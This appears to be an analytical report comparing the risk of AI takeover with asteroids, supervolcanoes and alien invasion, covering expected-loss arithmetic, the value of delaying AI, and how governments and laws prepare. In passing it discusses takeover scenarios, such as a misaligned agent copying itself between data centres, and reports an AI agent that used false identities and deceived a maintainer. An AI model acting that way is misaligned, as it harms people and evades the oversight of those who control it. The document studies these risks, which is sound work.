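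In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects AI to kill either few people or nearly everyone. He argues that people would fight back if the oceans were boiling, and then either they would win or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half of the passengers. Hospitals, power grids and armies also tend to keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise very quickly.

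Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that superintelligence leaves humanity extinct or keeps a few people as if in a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. He concludes that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people on average, but he seems to have counted only the 37 per cent of cases with many deaths as takeovers. If 10 of the other 63 percentage points were takeovers that killed hardly anyone, the average would fall to about 70 per cent. His argument that people would fight back is better than his estimate, although it applies less well to a gradual loss of control, in which people may never see a reason to fight.

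Greenblatt and Levin both think their disagreement shouldn't change what most people do. For someone who counts only present deaths, w is about 0.5 with Greenblatt's figure and 0.9 with Levin's.

### How small the weight can get before the order changes

The expected loss from AI is its probability times w, with natural extinction counted as 1. Using Ord's figures, AI ranks above all natural hazards together if:

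0.1 × w > 0.0001

AI comes first if a takeover is more than a thousandth as bad as extinction (w > 0.001). With the tournament superforecasters' figures, the break-even value of w rises to about 0.011.

| Probabilities | AI | Natural hazards | Break-even w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10% | 0.01% | 0.001 |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.0043% | 0.011 |
| Carlsmith's first estimate, with the ceiling from *Homo sapiens* | 5% | 0.115% | 0.023 |
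| Fodor for AI, with Ord for natural hazards | 0.0005% | 0.01% | 20 |

The weight w means something slightly different in each row. In Ord's row, it is an average that includes takeovers people survive. The superforecasters' row covers only extinction. For someone who cares only about human lives, extinction is equally bad whatever causes it, so w is 1. The weight can be lower only for someone who thinks the AI systems that replaced us would have some value of their own.

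Someone could rank natural hazards first if they believed either that AI is extremely unlikely to cause a catastrophe or that AI systems would make excellent successors. With Fodor's low estimate of the AI risk, AI would come first only if a takeover were more than 20 times as bad as extinction, which might be true if it led to suffering on an enormous scale. For the quality of the successors to put natural hazards first, m would have to be at least 0.999 with Ord's figures, or 0.989 with the superforecasters', assuming nothing of value follows an asteroid.

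Thinking that Barnett may well be right isn't enough to reverse the order. Someone who sees a 50% chance that AI systems would do exactly as well as people, and a 50% chance that they would create nothing of value, gets a w of 0.5. The order reverses only if the average value of an AI future is almost equal to that of a human one, which is plausible only to someone who thinks AI systems have a good chance of doing better than people. That person might still dread a takeover for the sake of everyone alive.

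Counting natural disasters that leave survivors doesn't change the ranking either. The highest estimate for eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres is about 1 in 170 per century. If each one killed a tenth of humanity, the average would be 4.7 million deaths per century. The superforecasters' chance of extinction from AI alone implies an average of 30 million deaths. Combining Ord's 10 per cent with Greenblatt's estimate that half of people would die gives 400 million.

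No reasonable weight on how bad an alien invasion would be makes up for its low probability. The highest estimate based on arrival times is about 1 in 6 million per century. Given the superforecasters' figure for AI, an invasion would have to be about 23,000 times as bad as extinction by AI for the two risks to rank equally. That seems implausible, because AI systems could presumably do anything terrible to people that aliens might do. However, the arrival-time estimate would be much too low if hidden alien machines were waiting for us to reach some threshold.

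### How much effort can achieve

A large expected loss is a reason to act only if people can reduce it. Surveys of large asteroids greatly lowered the estimated chance of a collision this century, and few other efforts against an existential risk have had such a clear result. But most of the remaining natural risk in Ord's estimates comes from supervolcanoes. Nobody knows how to stop an eruption, although stored food would help people survive one.

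Removing all natural risk for a century would lower Ord's total by 0.01 percentage points. Cutting the risk from AI by a thousandth would lower it by the same amount. With the superforecasters' figures, the risk from AI would have to fall by about 1 per cent to match the removal of all natural risk. Work on AI can therefore remove a much smaller share of the risk it addresses than work on asteroids does, and still prevent a larger expected loss.

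Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk of AI takeover. Some of it may raise the risk, while cataloguing asteroids has no comparable drawback. For example, a technique that makes AI systems more obedient also makes them more useful, which could lead companies to release them sooner.

Protection against natural hazards could also last longer. If people could abolish natural risk for good, the benefit would keep growing, while a transition to advanced AI happens only once. At Ord's rate of 1 in 10,000 per century, the protection would take about 105,000 years to prevent as much risk as removing the 10 per cent risk from AI. People in the next few centuries could do most of the work of building that protection, provided humanity survives this century.

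Against alien invasion there is little to do beyond being careful with messages, which costs almost nothing.

### Whether to delay advanced AI

The risks also affect each other. A superintelligent AI that did what people wanted might deflect asteroids or help people settle other planets, so delaying it would leave them exposed to natural hazards for longer. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) compared this added risk with the benefit of having more time to make AI safe.

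He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that safety research would take about 50 years to bring the risk close to zero. If progress were steady, each year of delay would cut the risk by one percentage point. He used Ord's figures for the other side of the comparison.

| Effect of one year's delay | Change in risk, in percentage points |
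|---|---|
| Risk from AI | −1 |
| All natural hazards | +0.0001 |
| Natural hazards, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics | +0.003 |

The benefit of delay is 10,000 times the risk it adds from natural hazards, and about 300 times the risk it adds from everything in the last row. McAleese says that if these were the only risks, people could wait a thousand years without much added danger. That goes a little too far, since at 0.003 percentage points a year, waiting a thousand years adds about 3 percentage points of risk.

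Other new technologies matter much more. Ord gives engineered pandemics 1 in 30 over the century, unforeseen man-made dangers 1 in 30, and other man-made dangers 1 in 50, which combine to about 8 per cent. If superintelligence came first, it might help people handle them. McAleese therefore thinks the answer could change if these risks were rising or were higher than the risk from AI. But the answer depends on how much a year's delay changes each risk. Spread evenly, 8 per cent over a century is about 0.09 points a year, so the benefit of delay would still be about 11 times the harm. Delay would do more harm than good only if a particularly dangerous technology was about to arrive, or if a year of safety research achieved much less than McAleese assumed.

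The yearly reduction of one point is McAleese's guess, and he calls it very uncertain. He argues that being within a factor of ten is good enough. That is true when the comparison is with natural hazards alone, but only just true when it includes risks from other technologies. Progress will also slow down if people solve the easy problems first. If research removes 2 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the reduction is still one point in the first year, but after about 120 years it falls below the 0.09 points that other dangers add each year, and waiting longer raises the total risk.

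The case for delay is weaker with the superforecasters' figures. If 50 years of steady work removed their 0.38 per cent risk from AI, each year of delay would reduce the risk by 0.0076 percentage points. They gave extinction from any cause a 1 per cent chance by 2100, which leaves about 0.62 per cent for everything except AI, or 0.0079 points a year. Each year of delay would then remove nearly as much risk as it added. Subtracting medians gives only a rough estimate, but it shows that the argument for delay depends on believing that the risk from AI is fairly high.

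McAleese also assumes that an aligned superintelligence would remove every other danger. If it couldn't, people would face those dangers with or without a delay, so waiting would add less risk than he calculates. But computer chips would keep improving during a delay, so more companies, some too small to afford a safety team, could eventually build a dangerous system. A war between great powers could also end the cooperation that had made the delay possible. McAleese prefers to slow risky technologies together and speed up protective ones, which Bostrom calls differential technological development, though he admits this may require more coordination than countries can manage.

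The calculation leaves out what people alive today would lose if advanced AI were delayed. Barnett thinks it could make them much richer and extend their lives. He thinks delay is probably bad for them if the risk of extinction is below about 1 in 3, a figure he takes from a model by the economist Chad Jones. In the same model, people whose enjoyment of extra wealth falls off quickly would accept far less risk, unless AI also helped them live longer.

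About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 60 million more people died. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point would save an average of 80 million people alive today if a takeover killed everyone, but only about 40 million if it killed half, as Greenblatt expects. For someone who counts only present lives, a year's delay that cut the risk by a point would therefore be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second. However, any realistic AI would save far fewer than 60 million people a year at first, since even a perfect medicine takes years to reach everyone, so a short delay is probably worthwhile if it really does cut the risk by a point. The case for delay is far stronger for anyone who gives much weight to future generations.

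Soares gives 4 to 1 odds that humanity would eventually lose to aliens or an alien AI if it never built superintelligence. But he also expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light years away, so delaying superintelligence by even several centuries would hardly affect that danger.

### Thorstad's objections to the arithmetic

David Thorstad, who thinks Ord's probabilities are too high, also objects to turning such probabilities into enormous expected losses. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that if the risk is high and stays high, humanity doesn't have much of a future to lose. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, and each century people survive is worth v, then humanity's expected future would be worth v / r if it were sure to survive this century, counting this century. With Ord's total risk of 1 in 6 in every century, that is the value of only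 six centuries.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f. Their chance of surviving it rises by f × r, so they gain:

f × r × (v / r) = f × v

Removing all of this century's risk would be worth one century of human life, whether the risk was 1 per cent or 50 per cent. This is a lot, but far less than the trillions of future lives that people often cite. Someone who believes the risk is very high should therefore expect less benefit from reducing it than they might think.

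*Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, also by Thorstad, adds that people who speak of securing a billion-year future often overlook how low existential risk would have to be. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, the risk could average no more than about 1 in 720,000 per century. Ord puts the risk from natural hazards alone at 1 in 10,000 per century. Thorstad also criticises estimates that assume the future population will be as large as Earth or the galaxy could support, since birth rates are falling and people may choose to keep the population small.

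The main reply is that the risk may not stay high. Ord thinks humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period that could end. If the risk fell to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one, humanity would then last about 10,000 centuries on average, and removing a 10 per cent risk from AI would add about 1,000 centuries to its expected future. This reply applies better to AI than to nuclear weapons, because much of the danger from AI may come in a single transition.

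Thorstad answers that people need a good reason to expect the risk to fall so far and stay low for so long. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but not against an AI that could follow. Another possible reason is that aligned AI would remove every other danger, but nobody knows whether it could. Some people reply that a small chance is enough, since a 1 per cent chance of such a safe future would still make removing the risk from AI worth about ten centuries. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion then depends on an unlikely outcome of huge value, and many people distrust such arguments.

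None of this changes the order of AI and asteroids much. The length of the future multiplies the loss from both, so it cancels out in a comparison of two ways for everyone to die. The objection matters more to someone choosing between AI safety and malaria nets. Without trillions of future people in the calculation, that choice depends on how many lives each is likely to save in the next few decades, and for AI safety that number depends on the probabilities that Thorstad disputes.

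## What governments and institutions assess and prepare for

Governments seldom multiply probability by loss to compare threats this large. Official comparisons use other criteria, mostly avoid ranking the threats, and differ in which danger from AI they include.

### RAND's assessment for the US government

In 2022 the US Congress passed a law, now in the *Domestic Security* title of the U.S. Code, that requires an assessment of threats to human civilisation. The law's examples are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe climate change and emerging technologies. The Department of Homeland Security asked RAND to do the assessment. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan et al., 2024) covers all six, with AI as the main emerging technology.

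Congress had asked for expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years. Willis and colleagues gave frequencies for impacts and supereruptions, but declined to compare all six threats by probability. The evidence for most of the threats was so thin that they would have had little confidence in any number. They also thought that focusing on probabilities "would submerge more information than it would reveal", because the threats arise in such different ways. Instead, they described each threat's causes, consequences and possible remedies, and the quality of the evidence.

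They sorted consequences into deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in economies and governments, and loss of human capability, including people's control over their surroundings. The law defines existential risk as human extinction, so an AI takeover that left everyone alive but powerless would not qualify, though it would still count as a severe loss of capability.

Willis and colleagues did not rank the six threats. They thought the evidence was good enough to call giant impacts and supereruptions very unlikely, but too weak to estimate how likely the other four were to cause a global catastrophe. They expected the risk from asteroids to stay constant or fall over the next decade and the risk from supervolcanoes to stay constant. The other four risks seemed to be rising, though they could not tell how much the risk from AI was rising.

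This is an honest way to write an assessment, but it gives officials little help in dividing a budget and tends to favour the best-understood threats. Willis and colleagues recommend developing plans where the evidence is adequate and funding research where it isn't. A government that did both would plan for asteroids and study AI, even if it thought AI was more dangerous. They partly guard against this by also recommending plans that can adapt when the uncertainty won't go away.

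The 2024 assessment treated AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, for example by giving a false warning of a nuclear attack or helping somebody design a pathogen. It discussed takeover only briefly, found no compelling evidence that it could happen within 30 years, and described the scenarios as thought exercises. Since then, an AI agent has used false identities to attack a real software project, and METR has said that Anthropic's models may have crossed an early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Neither shows that a takeover is likely, but it is now much harder to dismiss the possibility for three decades. The law requires a new assessment only every ten years, so the next is not due until 2033.

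### A foundation's five risks and Britain's 95

The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that promotes international cooperation, chose five threats for its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025): climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and near-Earth asteroids. According to Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025), the probabilities vary, but any of the five could harm a large part of humanity. The foundation seems to have chosen threats mainly because they need better global governance, which would explain why it included asteroids with much more likely dangers.

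The Global Challenges Foundation's AI chapter is about software that analyses intelligence and recommends actions to commanders. It warns that such software gives people less time to think, and that in a nuclear command system it could raise false alarms or make a country doubt that it could strike back after an attack. These risks don't require an AI system with aims of its own. For example, a war could start if a program misread a radar signal and a general believed it.

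Takeover needs different remedies. Keeping a person in charge of every launch decision would help against a faulty program, but it would do little to stop a misaligned agent from copying itself between commercial data centres. The two dangers overlap, though, since a misaligned system could take over more easily if armies had already given it weapons. The Global Challenges Foundation used to take a broader view, and its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* covered AI in general, along with pandemics and supervolcanoes.

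The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of a classified assessment. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials score 95 risks from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, looking two years ahead for malicious acts and five years ahead for everything else. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen ranks near the top, with a catastrophic impact and a 5 to 25 per cent chance.

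The scales suit emergency planning but can't distinguish between the threats compared here. The lowest likelihood score covers everything below 0.2 per cent, so an event with a 1 in 600 chance gets the same score as an impact by an asteroid over 10 km across, which has at most a 1 in 50 million chance in five years. On the impact scale, the loss of drinking water already gets the maximum score of 5, so human extinction couldn't score higher. Officials also plan for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely extremes.

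AI's likelihood score would depend on whose estimate the officials accepted. If the risk is spread evenly over time, the superforecasters' estimate for extinction by AI comes to about 0.02 per cent in five years, which is in the bottom band. Ord's comes to about 0.5 per cent, one band up, and Hubinger's to at least 5 per cent, which would put AI in the same likelihood band as the pandemic. An even spread is a poor model for AI, but the range of results shows how much disagreement a single official score would leave out.

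In practice AI gets no such score, because the government treats it as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) lists AI among 26 such risks, and officials also consider how it worsens sudden emergencies such as cyberattacks. That approach suits gradual disempowerment fairly well but not a sudden takeover. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The July guide still classes it that way.

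| Assessment | How it compares threats | AI danger it covers | Asteroids | Aliens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues, 2024 | Consequences, evidence and trends; no ranking | Mostly AI worsening other threats; takeover briefly | One of six threats | Not among the six |
| Global Challenges Foundation, 2025 | Separate essays; no ranking | Military decisions | One of five threats | Not among the five |
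| UK Government, 2026 | Scores for likelihood and impact | Chronic risk that worsens emergencies | Not in the guide's list of most significant risks | Not in that list |

RAND left out aliens because it kept to the threats Congress had named. But Congress named those as examples, and the same law calls for a comprehensive list that includes even very unlikely threats. Alien invasion would qualify, though it probably deserves only a line in a table. The British method would exclude it as an extreme case. The foundation presents its five threats as the biggest and doesn't discuss those it rejected.

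### How astronomers update an asteroid's risk

Asteroids are the threat governments have prepared for most thoroughly. Astronomers have catalogued nearly all the large ones near Earth and rate new finds on the Torino scale, which combines the chance of a collision with the energy it would release. The scale runs from 0, for objects that will almost certainly miss or are too small to do damage, to 10, for objects that are certain to hit and cause a global catastrophe.

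The asteroid 2024 YR4, found in December 2024, tested this system. It is about 60 m wide, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026). That is big enough to devastate a city but far too small to threaten humanity. Its hazard rating rose to 3, the highest since the asteroid Apophis reached 4 in 2004. When the chance of an impact in 2032 passed 1 per cent, the International Asteroid Warning Network, a voluntary group of observatories and space agencies, issued its first threat notice. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) calls it the most dangerous asteroid found in twenty years.

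| Date of estimate | Possible target in 2032 | Chance of impact |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | Earth | Just over 1% |
| 18 February 2025 | Earth | 3.1% |
| 24 February 2025 | Earth | 0.004% |
| April 2025 | Moon | 3.8% |
| June 2025 | Moon | 4.3% |
| March 2026 | Moon | Ruled out |

A simple model shows why the chance rose before it fell. Suppose that on the day in question the asteroid could be anywhere along a line of length L, with every point equally likely, and that the Earth, which is 12,756 km wide, covers part of that line. The chance of a collision is then:

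P = 12,756 km / L

A 1 per cent chance of impact means that L, the length of the line of possible positions, is about 1.3 million km. If better observations shorten the line to 411,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1 per cent. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to zero. It is therefore normal for the estimated chance to rise at first, even for an asteroid that is going to miss. If the estimates are sound, about 31 of every 32 asteroids that reach 3.1 per cent will miss.

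The same thing happened with the Moon. NASA reported that one more observation by the James Webb Space Telescope had improved knowledge of the asteroid's position by nearly 20 per cent and raised the chance of a lunar impact from 3.8 to 4.3 per cent. The simple model would have predicted about 4.75 per cent, but the rise can be smaller because real uncertainty is greatest in the middle of the line and decreases towards the ends. In February 2026 the telescope found the asteroid again, and NASA (2026) now expects it to pass 21,200 km from the Moon's surface.

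Nobody can update an estimate of the risk of AI takeover this way. Two careful people who read about the July 2026 incident could change their estimates by very different amounts, because no equation connects an agent's conduct in a test with the chance of humans losing control of the world. There is also no agreed figure, like the astronomers' 1 per cent, at which somebody has to send a warning.

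### What the deflection test proved

In 2022, NASA practiced deflecting an asteroid in the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART). A spacecraft weighing just under 600 kg hit the asteroid Dimorphos at roughly 6 km a second. Dimorphos is about 150 m across and orbits a larger asteroid. NASA had defined success as changing the time it takes to complete an orbit by at least 73 seconds, and the impact changed it by about 33 minutes. Debris flying off the surface pushed Dimorphos more than the collision itself did.

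The impact changed Dimorphos's speed by about 2.7 mm a second, and the resulting shift in its position grows with time. An asteroid the size of 2024 YR4 would have about a sixteenth of Dimorphos's mass, so a similar hit could shift it by roughly the Earth's radius within five years, provided it didn't break up. An asteroid 10 km across would be about 300,000 times as heavy as Dimorphos, so the same hit would move it only a few metres in ten years.

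DART is therefore good evidence that people could protect a city from an asteroid with several years' notice, but weak evidence that they could stop another Chicxulub. Stopping an object that large would take a far more powerful method, probably nuclear explosives, or many decades of warning. A large comet might arrive too soon after its discovery for people to build such a system, or to try again if the first attempt failed.

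### Rules for contact with aliens

The only established plan for aliens covers what to do after finding a signal. Astronomers and lawyers at the International Academy of Astronautics, an independent body of space experts, first agreed on principles in 1989 and revised them in 2010. The academy's latest version is the *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated 1 June. According to the International Academy of Astronautics (2026), more than 350 researchers took part in the revision, which was meant to account for deepfakes and viral rumours.

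Under the principles, anyone who finds a possible signal should get other observatories to check it with different instruments. If it holds up, the discoverers should tell the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General, and keep the data in at least two places. They should not reply until after international consultations, through the UN and similar bodies, on whether to answer and what to say. The new version also covers signs of technology other than radio signals, such as waste heat from enormous structures, and addresses the safety of researchers who face harassment.

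These principles have no legal force. The International Academy of Astronautics is not a government body, and most of the provisions are worded as what researchers "should" do. A wealthy person with a large transmitter could ignore them. Even a willing researcher would not know how long to wait for the consultations, because the academy leaves their procedure to a separate agreement. The principles also exclude messages that people send before detecting extraterrestrial intelligence, which critics of METI most want to restrict.

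The principles promote honesty and order rather than defence, and following them could increase the danger. Under them, discoverers should publish any information they find in a signal. In Turchin's scenario, where the signal contains a dangerous AI program, publication would give everyone the program at once. Secrecy might not help much, though, since anybody with a suitable telescope could pick up the same signal. A better precaution might be to agree in advance not to run code from space on a networked computer, which would take almost no resources.

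No comparable plan exists for an invasion, which is probably about right given how unlikely one seems.

### The first laws on advanced AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and protects employees who raise concerns. The law addresses loss of control directly, unlike the foundation's chapter on military AI. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a single incident in which a model evades its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

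The definition would cover an early, violent stage of a takeover, but not a gradual loss of control in which nobody is hurt. The reporting rule is also narrow. It probably would not have applied to the July 2026 test incident, since nobody was injured and the agent deceived an outside maintainer instead of its developer, even though people could learn from small failures like that.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's new law goes further and will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

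These laws should make it harder for a company to hide a problem. But the California and New York laws mostly require disclosure and don't limit how much risk a model may pose. They are more like the telescopes than the deflection mission, although the companies do much of the monitoring themselves.

International proposals are at an earlier stage. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Guterres can't compel any country to join, and his term ends on 31 December, so a successor will have to pursue the proposal.

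Diplomacy on military AI has gone on longer but has achieved little more. The Global Challenges Foundation describes a 2024 UN resolution that 165 countries supported and two opposed, and a political declaration on responsible military use that more than 50 countries have endorsed. Neither is binding. UN talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2017, have yet to produce a treaty, partly because they require consensus, which allows any major military power to block one.

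### Why preparation doesn't follow estimated risk

The chance that an asteroid over 1 km across will hit the Earth this century is now about 1 in 100,000. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction by AI is 380 times higher, even though it is lower than most experts' estimates. Yet only asteroids have a near-complete catalogue, a warning network and a tested defence. Some of the difference between the two estimates is due to the success of asteroid surveys, which brought the impact figure down. But even the old long-run figure of 1 in 5,000 was only about a nineteenth of the superforecasters' figure for AI, and most impacts of that size would leave survivors.

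This is partly because asteroids are easy to measure. When Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of the large ones, both knew what would count as success, and NASA could report how many were left to find. A legislature that wanted to cut the risk of AI takeover by 90 per cent would have no way to tell whether it had succeeded. It could set targets for measurable things, such as the number of audits or the time companies take to report incidents, but a company could meet all of them and still build a misaligned system.

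DART cost about $325 million, a small sum for a government, whereas slowing AI would also mean giving up its benefits. Willis and colleagues account for this with net risk, the risk that remains after counting a technology's benefits and any precautions. They find the idea useful for AI but not for asteroids. However, AI's benefits are a weak reason to skip inexpensive precautions such as incident reports.

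Unlike the search for asteroids, AI safety regulation has faced industry lobbying. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill. It's hard to tell how much the lobbying mattered, since some independent researchers also disliked the first bill, and Anthropic publicly supported the second.

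AI companies also control much of the evidence. An astronomer in any country can check NASA's orbit for 2024 YR4, but an outsider who doubts a company's safety claims usually needs that company's permission to examine the model. This makes AI risk even harder to measure, though a law could require companies to give outsiders access.

The final difficulty is a lack of authority. Like the academy's principles on aliens, the asteroid warning network is voluntary and carries no penalties. It works well because every country wants the same warning, but agreement could break down once somebody had to act. Asteroid 2024 YR4's possible impact sites stretched from the eastern Pacific across South America and Africa to South Asia. A deflection that only partly worked could have moved the impact from one country to another, and no international body has the power to decide whether to take that risk.

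With AI, countries disagree before that stage, because each may gain by going ahead while others hold back. Four days before Guterres's appeal, President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026). Six countries and ten companies had already signed a looser agreement that month, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, in which they promise outside testing "where appropriate" but set no common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that neither the United States nor China, where most of the leading developers are, had signed.
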